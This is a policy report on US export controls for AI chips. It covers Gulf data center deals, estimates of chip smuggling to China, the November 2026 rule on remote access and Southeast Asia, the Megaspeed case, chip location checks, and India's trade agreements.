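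The war does not seem to have stopped construction for long, if at all. State-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect their workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December 2026 G42's data center subsidiary, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The buildings were entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, so the campus was not yet running and 4% of its planned capacity had been built. Khazna was also about to hand over a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

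Humain's AMD systems were already supplying computing power to customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Its 84-megawatt expansion with Nvidia was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with larger installations from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain has not named. Saudi Arabia will own the chips, including those the American customer uses.

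The number of chips that have arrived is less clear, because neither the buyers nor the Commerce Department has given a running total of deliveries under the November 2025 licenses. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes a sizable installation by another Emirati company, but the expansion also includes a data center in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may not be in the UAE.

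For Humain, money and customers could soon be bigger constraints than licenses. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking billions in new capital by September. Hancock (2026) warned in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that customers might be hard to find. Al-Eqtisadiah put the first funding round at $2.5 billion, and Humain insisted that its plan for more than six gigawatts was on schedule. The following month, Humain signed the cloud company Nebius as the first customer for its large campus at Neom, a new development in the country's northwest, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

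### Authoritarian use

Both countries are monarchies without competitive national elections, and their security services could use AI for surveillance. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE, when finished, will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. CSET warns that once a government runs its own AI infrastructure, Americans can see little of how it trains models or what it uses them for. American companies might also keep quiet about human rights to protect their access to Gulf money.

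Supporters of the deals answer that these governments will use AI anyway, and that American companies can at least build security, record-keeping and rules for responsible use into the systems. CSET broadly agrees, provided Washington sets up proper oversight. The argument is reasonably strong where an American company runs the cloud and can close an account, but it is weak for Humain's own sites and weaker still for chips that the Emirati armed forces can now buy without a license. The July 2026 rule also lacks the AI Diffusion Rule's ban on using approved operators' chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

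### Compute moved offshore

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argues that the United States should not replace its old dependence on Middle Eastern oil with dependence on the region's data centers. If American developers come to rely on Abu Dhabi for a large part of their computing power, the Emirati government gains influence over them, and a regional war could cut off their access.

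The Middle East Institute replies that the United States is competing with China in total computing power and needs partners abroad to keep its lead. Gulf data centers can also serve customers in Asia and Africa. A data center in Abu Dhabi adds to total American computing power if American companies have more chips than they can house and power at home, but if chips are scarce, every chip installed there is one fewer in Texas or Virginia. The promise of matching investment is supposed to ease this concern, but it has no amount or deadline, so it is hard to give it much weight.

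Iran's attacks have since strengthened the objection by showing that an enemy can damage commercial data centers in the Gulf and disrupt a cloud service for months. Spreading sites out and burying them would reduce the danger, but the cost could cancel some of the advantage of cheap Gulf energy. The dependence is small for now because the campus has not opened yet.

### Conflicts of interest

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, calls the July 2026 rule part of a "corrupt deal". In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she alleges that the royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that the president gained $263 million from the deal.

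In a second transaction, the state-backed Emirati investment company MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid with USD1, a digital token from World Liberty Financial that is meant to stay worth one dollar (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The issuer of such a token typically invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. $2 billion would earn $80 million a year at 4% interest. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025, according to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee.

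The overlap in time between the payments and the policy does not prove an exchange. The administration's stated reasons for helping the UAE do not involve cryptocurrency. The policy also dates partly from the Biden administration, which approved chips for Microsoft's site in the UAE and made the country a Major Defense Partner. A different president might well have licensed many of the same chips.

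But the stated grounds for the July rule don't easily explain why the Bureau "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX. The rule gives no reason for singling out MGX, which is an investor, while the other commercial buyers it names are AI and technology companies that would plausibly run data centers. The Commerce Department might be able to clear this up, and Warren has called for the Commerce Secretary to testify.

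### Remaining ties with China

Critics of the July rule fear that G42 could lease its new computing power to Beijing, according to Il Foglio. CSET accepts that G42 made a serious effort to cut its Chinese ties, but notes that reports of possible diversion from the UAE to Chinese companies have continued. The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff allege that a firm connected to Sheikh Tahnoon's business interests outside G42 has links to the Chinese military. G42 sold its Chinese holdings, but Saudi Arabia is not known to have given up its own, such as its stake in Zhipu.

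The Bureau replies that the UAE has effective export controls and works closely with an American export control office in the country. The Bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access also narrows the leasing loophole that critics pointed to in July. A Saudi investment in a Chinese developer is less worrying than diversion, because it does not by itself give that developer American chips. It could still bring Chinese staff or software into a project, so the reported bans on both matter.

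These protections depend on enforcement. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reports that the Bureau laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget, after years of complaints that it was understaffed and underfunded. The think tank wants the Bureau to specify what G42 and Humain must do, including following American cybersecurity standards and reporting on their security measures. Officials can check Humain's record whenever it applies for a license. The next fixed occasion to check G42's record is April 6, 2027, when its approval expires unless the Bureau extends it.

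## Southeast Asia and Brazil: Chinese customers and the November 2026 license rule

G42 and Humain had to negotiate for their chips, but until November 2026 most companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil could import the same chips without an American license. Chinese companies could not get these chips at home, so many rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centers. Smugglers moved other chips through the region to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule of November 19, 2026 targets both practices. It also requires companies in the five countries to apply for licenses to import chips for their own use.

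### Why the data centers are there

Singapore became the region's main data center hub because it has many undersea cables, a large financial industry and reliable courts. But it has little land and imports nearly all its fuel. Its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed only in 2022, with limits, so developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had land and electricity close to Singapore's cables.

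American hyperscalers came to Southeast Asia to serve banks, shops and ministries in a region of almost 700 million people. Chinese companies such as ByteDance wanted those customers too, but they also wanted access to the advanced chips that US rules kept out of China. An operator in Johor could install those chips in large numbers and rent them to almost anyone. Chinese demand helps explain the rapid growth that SemiAnalysis projected for Malaysia's data centers.

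### Diverted chips and rented chips

In a typical diversion case, a buyer in a permitted country lies about who will use the servers or where they will go, and the servers are later shipped to China. This breaks American export law and sometimes the law of the country where the buyer made the false statement.

American law mostly allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As late as May 31, 2026, the Bureau told genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules that they did not have to stop their ongoing business.

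A Chinese-owned company could rent advanced chips in Malaysia without a license but needed one to own them there. Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese users. The Bureau may disagree with some operators who believed they were acting lawfully.

Washington has different remedies for rented computing power and smuggled servers. An operator in Johor can close a Chinese customer's account and use billing records to see how much the customer rented. Neither is possible once a server has reached Shenzhen. But customs officers might find a smuggled server in a warehouse, while they have nothing to inspect when a customer logs in from abroad.

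### How many chips smugglers moved

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because successful smugglers leave little evidence. In June, CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Part of the evidence came from sellers' advertisements. Listings that gave stock levels averaged around 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable, so it used a probabilistic model that gives a range of possible totals.

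Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period, through the end of 2025, and measures computing power in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to diverted or missing chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a median of 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of that range is close to the documented total, so the estimate gives little weight to the possibility that prosecutors and reporters overstated their cases.

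| Estimate | What it counts | Range | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 660,000 |

Epoch AI reports that the documented 300,000 equal roughly a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, which puts that legal supply at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the median, the smuggled share of China's total is then:

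660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%

The same calculation gives 19% at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top. Even 19% would be a serious failure of the controls, and at 57%, smugglers would have supplied more of China's compute than all its legal sources combined.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought just over 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Smugglers may therefore have brought in more computing power than Nvidia and AMD sold to China openly. The comparison is better suited to training than to running models, because it undercounts the H20's capacity for running them, with about 1.5 million H20s counted as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

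Customs records provide a separate check on Malaysia's role. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 H100s at their release price, ignoring the cost of other server parts. Newer chips give more computing power per dollar, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher.

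Smuggling would produce a gap like this if exporters hid shipments from Malaysian customs while importers declared them in China, where American export law does not apply. But countries also record goods in transit differently, and not every server contains advanced AI chips. Epoch AI describes the data only as consistent with smuggling.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Rented compute is harder to estimate because it never crosses a border and cloud companies seldom publish their customers' contracts. The best indication of its scale is the electricity Chinese tenants plan to use. By CSIS's figures, ByteDance expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, enough for at most 628,000 H100s. That one company's leased capacity could provide about as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China through 2025.

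This was planned capacity, and a data center can stand half empty for years. Some of it may go to recommending TikTok videos to Southeast Asian users instead of training language models. The comparison still suggests that a policy aimed only at smuggling would miss a large part of the compute available to Chinese developers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has been central to both debates. It supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That business was largely lawful before November 2026, but American officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which was already illegal.

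The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). American agents visited Megaspeed that month to check where the equipment was, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

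Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025, before it knew of the American one. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes how companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They could not establish this from Singapore's records alone, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for information.

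The ministry complains that Super Micro, the American company that supplied servers, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the suspected false declarations. They warned her for giving them information she knew was inaccurate and barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in the country since the inquiry began.

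On December 8, 2026, American prosecutors accused a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, of financing server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating the servers' shipment to China. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), the indictment describes a scheme involving more than $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips. It also charges a co-founder and a former sales manager of Super Micro, who were both first charged in March. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, while Shao and the former sales manager are fugitives.

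Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. No court has tested the new allegations. The $2.5 billion covers the whole alleged scheme, so it isn't an estimate of what went through Megaspeed.

The case had political consequences well before the indictment. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, amid scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the Commerce Department released its new rule four days later.

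### A license for serving Chinese customers

The November rule controls exports of advanced chips but does not treat cloud computing itself as an export. An exporter now needs a license to send these chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. The requirement also applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

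In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also covers computing power supplied indirectly, such as through a reseller.

The requirement also covers chips already in place. American export law treats a change in an item's use within one country as a "transfer", even if the item never moves. If a data center in Johor bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents a large number of them to a company in Beijing, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

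Under the de minimis rules, a foreign-made product can be exempt from US controls if American parts make up a small enough share of its value. That exemption does not help under the November rule, which applies to the controlled chip inside the finished product.

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions." Applying by the deadline may not be enough, because the text requires operators to have obtained the license by then. Public comments are due by January 19, so if the Bureau changes the rule in response, operators would have less than a month to adjust before the deadline.

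The Bureau will review applications case by case, without a general presumption of approval or denial. Outcomes are hard to predict, but the policy is less strict than the presumption of denial that has applied to most direct exports of advanced chips to China. It also lets the administration approve some Chinese customers as part of a wider bargain with Beijing.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

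The Bureau defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the relevant chips. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

At the H100's release price, those chips would cost about $26 million. About 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips provide the same total computing power. An operator in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer supplies 15.8 million TPP and needs a license. It could avoid the requirement by cutting the Chinese rental to 757 chips and renting the rest to someone else.

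A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3, two years after DeepSeek did, but not a frontier model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3 in 2024, which would take 758 chips about 3,680 hours, or five months. It used H800 chips, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections.

The threshold applies to each data center individually and to "linked" data centers combined. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The provision should prevent an operator from staying under the threshold by splitting one large Chinese contract among several buildings and managing them as a single service.

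Genuinely separate sites count separately, so the rule should affect training more than everyday use. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so a developer loses a lot by scattering them among unconnected data centers. Requests from users of a finished model are mostly independent, so ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each could answer them almost as well as one site with 7,000.

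The rule's introduction is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. One passage describes computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, while others refer to "companies". A data center could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each if operators may count each customer separately, but only one at that level if they must add the customers together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how operators must add up capacity as key subjects for public comments.

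### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement for serving Chinese customers does not cover "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The Bureau excludes them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

This makes the rule much less disruptive for companies like ByteDance and Alibaba. TikTok can still use a Malaysian data center to recommend videos, and an online store can still use one to recommend products. Users in Malaysia and Indonesia also benefit, because the apps they already use might otherwise work less well.

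The exemption is hard to enforce because recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips. If ByteDance rents 5,000 H100s for TikTok and uses 1,000 of them at night to train a chatbot, an operator that sees only the number of chips and their electricity use might not notice. The operator would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect its work more closely, which many customers would resist.

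### Licenses for five countries

The other main requirement depends on where the chips are going, regardless of who will use them. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A Brazilian hospital that wants its own AI server therefore has to wait for an American license even if it has no Chinese customers or owners.

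Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt, provided a monthly report is filed, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster adds that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the report.

The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. It lets Microsoft bring chips into Malaysia for its own data center without a license, but the restriction on serving Chinese companies applies to data centers everywhere. If Microsoft intends to supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP from that site, the chips still need a license.

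| | Serving Chinese customers | Chips for the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centers anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | More than 12 million TPP for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau | Any export or transfer of covered chips |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies headquartered in the US, with monthly reports |
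| Chips already installed | License needed by February 17, 2027 to keep serving such customers above the threshold | License needed for a later transfer |

Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day grace period for chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

### Why these five countries

The Bureau's stated reason is that the five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The evidence is strongest for Malaysia, where the customs figures show a gap of billions of dollars and Chinese companies are large tenants. For Singapore, the evidence is the Megaspeed investigation and several prosecutions over false statements about servers.

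The license rule probably covers Thailand and Indonesia partly as a preventive measure. Both are close to Malaysia and have growing data center industries, so a Chinese company that lost access in Johor could look for space in Batam or Bangkok. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had already drafted chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand.

Brazil is the hardest case to explain, because it is far from the Asian shipping routes and has no publicly known smuggling case on the scale of those in Malaysia and Singapore. But it has plentiful renewable electricity and growing ties with Chinese technology companies. In late 2025, TikTok announced plans for a very large data center in the northeastern state of Ceará. The Bureau may have feared that Chinese demand would move to Brazil once computing power became harder to obtain in Southeast Asia, but this is an inference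 from Brazil's circumstances, and the official reason is too general to confirm it.

The list leaves out Vietnam, the Gulf states and Central Asia because chip exports to most of them already required licenses under the 2023 rule, and the new rule restores those requirements. India is also left out, but its companies can still import advanced chips without a license. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so an Indian or Turkish data center company has a reason to check its customers carefully now, before its country comes under review.

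### Chip designers and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A less noticed part of the rule affects chip designers in the five countries. American rules presume that certain advanced chips are powerful AI chips subject to strict controls, unless the factory or packaging company overcomes that presumption. The Bureau has now left fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country that needs licenses for AI chips.

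The rule is meant to stop chip designers in restricted countries from using advanced factories elsewhere to make their own AI chips. But a startup in Penang or Singapore that designs car processors could also face more paperwork, because it would have fewer ways to show that its chip belongs in a different category.

The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced closed models. But it keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, so American law still covers advanced chips made in Taiwan.

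### How governments responded

Singapore's government said in November that it had agreed to continue discussions with Washington about Megaspeed. Under a policy that predates the rule, Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes companies that lie to get around them. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offenses including fraud over the purchase of servers. A fifth person received 41 charges on November 13 in a case involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight AI chips, a common number, the total was about 7,300 chips.

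Under this approach, Singapore punishes lying to a supplier more reliably than the export itself. A company that tells Dell or Super Micro it will keep its servers in Singapore and then ships them to China may be guilty of fraud. If the company made no false statement to anyone, Singapore would have less reason to act, even though the shipment broke American law.

Malaysia has moved closer to controlling the chips directly. Since July 2025 its trade ministry has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice for the export, transshipment or transit of American high-performance AI chips. On November 12, 2026, shortly before the American rule came out, the government said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

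Such a law could strengthen Malaysia's case for licenses, or eventually for removal from the list. It could also help the government learn how much of the country's electricity goes to foreign customers. But Malaysia would be policing its own data center industry partly for Washington's benefit, and it has no public promise of easier access to chips in return.

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers across Southeast Asia. He thinks Malaysia will suffer most and the effects will spread to Thailand and Indonesia. His forecast is plausible because Malaysian developers planned many of their buildings for Chinese tenants. American hyperscalers could take some of the space, and the exemption makes it easier for them to fill it with chips. But they may not want every building at the rent a Chinese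 company had agreed to pay.

Members of Congress who had long demanded the rule supported it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### What the rule could cost Chinese developers

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). A delay of about six months would matter a great deal because a model can fall behind the leaders within a year.

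However, the condition is hard to meet. Moonshot would keep some access if it got a license, stayed below the threshold or rented from operators that ignored the rule. It might also replace some of the lost capacity with chips in China. The forecast is better evidence that rented compute matters to Chinese developers than of how much the rule will slow them.

Some demand could also move from renting to smuggling. A company that could lawfully rent 10,000 chips in Johor had little reason to buy smuggled ones. If the Bureau refuses a license, smuggled chips become more attractive, and they are much harder for the United States to monitor or cut off than rented ones. The rule will reduce Chinese access only to the extent that officials can restrict renting and smuggling at the same time.

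### Doubts about enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce a rule that its own press release credits to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The arrangement shows that the rule has White House support, but the specialists who will handle applications may have had less influence over the details.

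Those specialists were already short-staffed, and they now have to handle applications from five more countries, monthly reports on American companies' chips and questions about data centers around the world. A single investigation can take a long time. In the Megaspeed case, almost a year and a half passed between the visit to the company's offices in June 2025 and the indictment of Shao.

Foreign data center operators will do much of the initial checking. A careful operator can often learn from company records that a customer registered in Singapore has a parent company in Hong Kong, which these rules treat as part of China. It is harder to find out that a seemingly independent reseller is buying computing power for a Chinese developer. Operators with empty data centers and large debts also have a strong incentive not to investigate customers thoroughly.

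The Bureau's main threat against such operators is to deny them future chips. The threat should work well on a company that plans to expand, since its business depends on buying each new generation. It is weaker against a company set up for one contract, because the owners could close it and start another.

The threat against governments is less precise. Washington will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, additional license requirements, a lower export control status or bans on particular companies. A government that openly helped smugglers would clearly be tolerating evasion. Singapore is a less certain case, because it prosecutes fraud and cooperates with American investigators but declines to enforce American export controls as such. If Washington punished Singapore for that policy, it could lose the help of a police force that opened the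 Megaspeed inquiry without an American request.

### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Congress could give the controls a firmer legal basis. The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. The November rule regulates cloud services indirectly, by controlling the chips, and leaves much of the Bureau's 2009 opinion in place. A statute could settle whether the government may regulate the service itself, and it would be harder for a later administration to undo than a rule.

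In early December lawmakers were also considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defense bill and waiting to learn what President Trump would accept, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Congress has debated since 2025 whether to require chips to confirm their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make this a condition for exporting advanced chips and require sellers to report suspected diversion.

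A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply to a server there would take at least:

(2 × 2,600) ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

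A chip in Johor could reply to the server in a millisecond or two. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the reply arrive faster than the signal can travel. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers of the server. The method doesn't need to reveal the chip's exact address or what it is computing.

The check works only if the secret key stays inside the chip, because anyone who copied the key could respond from Johor on behalf of a chip in China. Chips without a network connection can't respond, but officials would still know which chips hadn't responded and could ask their owners to produce them, which is much better than visiting data centers at random. Most chips already smuggled into China would escape the check, unless the manufacturer could add the feature through a software update and the new owners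 chose to install it.

Location checks would do nothing about remote access. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Johor, the chip would correctly report its location. To enforce the limit of 12 million TPP, officials would still have to find out who was using it.

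## India and smaller partners: chips as part of wider agreements

India can import AI chips without an American license, but chips come up in its trade talks with Washington. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Vietnam do need licenses, and their leaders have raised the subject alongside minerals, a peace agreement and tariffs. Kenya needs no license, but a data center that Microsoft and G42 planned there has stalled over money and electricity. When chips are one item among many, it is hard to tell what a government gave up to get them. The results are easier to compare, and Armenia, the smallest of the five countries, has the largest publicly known license and a working data center.

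### India under successive chip rules

India started with an advantage. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved it to A:5, the group of favored partners that the UAE joined only in July 2026. Export Compliance Training Institute's *India Is Movin’ On Up* explains that the move ended some license requirements for India and made several exceptions to other requirements available. India is also outside Group D, so the October 2023 license requirement did not affect its buyers.

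The AI Diffusion Rule would have affected India, which it put in tier 2. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, expressed little concern about this. By 2027, one approved Indian company could have had about three times as many chips as xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known cluster. India's government was planning to provide only 10,000 to 18,000 chips.

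Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicted that India would quickly reach its ordinary national cap and recommended a higher one. Takshashila compared the limits with a small public program, while Carnegie considered the whole Indian market. Carnegie's concern seems justified, since the rule gave India, with 1.4 billion people, the same ordinary cap as Latvia, with 1.9 million.

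The US withdrew the rule in May 2025, which left India with no cap. Carnegie warned that month that new controls on Southeast Asia would push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. The November 2026 rule leaves India off its list of five countries, so a rush of orders from unfamiliar Indian companies in 2027 would suggest that Carnegie was right.

### Public chips and private data centers

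India's cabinet approved a public AI program, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024. Private cloud companies install the chips, and the government pays part of the rent for startups, universities and public bodies that use them. By the end of 2025 the government counted about 38,000 chips in the program, well above its original goal. The chips vary in make and age, so the total can't be compared with a count of H100s. At 2,000 watts each they would use 76 megawatts, or about 2.5% of the capacity of the three-gigawatt campus that Reliance announced in Gujarat.

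American companies are planning on a much larger scale. Google said in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam. In December, Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for cloud and AI in India over four years, and Amazon announced $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. None of the three has said how many AI chips it will buy with the money.

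India is helping to pay for data centers through its tax system. Its 2026–27 national budget offers foreign companies that set up new ones a tax break until 2047, Business Standard (2026) reports. A company that builds now could benefit for about two decades, several times the useful life of an AI chip.

### What the US-India trade texts say about chips

President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched talks on a bilateral trade agreement in February 2025. At the same meeting, they started a technology initiative called TRUST and promised a joint roadmap by the end of the year for building American-origin AI infrastructure in India. The roadmap was supposed to identify obstacles to financing, powering and connecting large data centers. Once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone, it no longer had to cover chip licenses.

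A year later the two governments agreed on a framework for an interim trade deal. The *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), from India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, commits them to "significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most AI systems use. India also intends to buy $500 billion of American energy, aircraft, precious metals, technology and coking coal over five years. The statement gives no separate figure for chips.

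The United States sought to sell chips to India, whereas in the Gulf, buyers sought permission to import them and the United States asked for investment in return. India agreed to end import licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American information and communication technology, and to cut tariffs on American goods, including industrial products and soybean oil. The United States would charge an 18% tariff on many Indian goods.

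Carnegie had suggested in 2025 that Washington use chips to persuade India to lower trade barriers, switch from Russian to American oil and gas, and act against chip smuggling. The joint statement addresses some of these aims, with tariff cuts, energy purchases and cooperation on export controls, but it does not mention Russian oil. There is also little sign that India made these concessions in exchange for chips. It could already import them, and relief from American tariffs is a more obvious motive.

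India got no assurance that its access will last. The statement contains no promise to keep chip exports free of licenses, so a future American rule could restrict them without contradicting it.

On China, the governments agreed to act against the "non-market policies of third parties" and to cooperate on investment reviews. They did not name any country or set conditions for Chinese equipment in Indian data centers. Washington had less reason to ask for such conditions than it had with G42, because India had left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021.

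### Pax Silica

Two weeks after the trade statement, India joined Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. The group covers everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and AI models. The State Department says members look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "countries of concern". In the declaration they sign, members also promise to "build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow".

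Indian and American officials signed the Pax Silica Declaration for India's entry into the US-led coalition on February 20, 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. They also signed a bilateral statement on an "India-US AI Opportunity Partnership", according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026). India was the tenth signatory of the declaration, after the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The two countries also promised innovation-friendly regulation and a rapid buildout of trusted AI systems, according to Punjab Outlook's *United States and India Sign Pax Silica Declaration*.

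Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees Pax Silica as the public face of the effort to sell American technology abroad. It disagrees with commentators who see the group as a club that could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, noting that its declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. Word counts are weak evidence, but India's membership fits Carnegie's reading fairly well, because India makes few advanced chips that the group could withhold and is a very large market for AI.

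Membership has not determined who gets chips. Singapore signed the declaration and still came under the new license requirement in November 2026. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced license-free chips for the UAE in July, it did not mention the group. India had open access before it joined. A member that fears future restrictions gets regular contact, through the group, with the officials who might impose them, which could be useful but is not a guarantee.

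### Kazakhstan: a large memorandum and a small cluster

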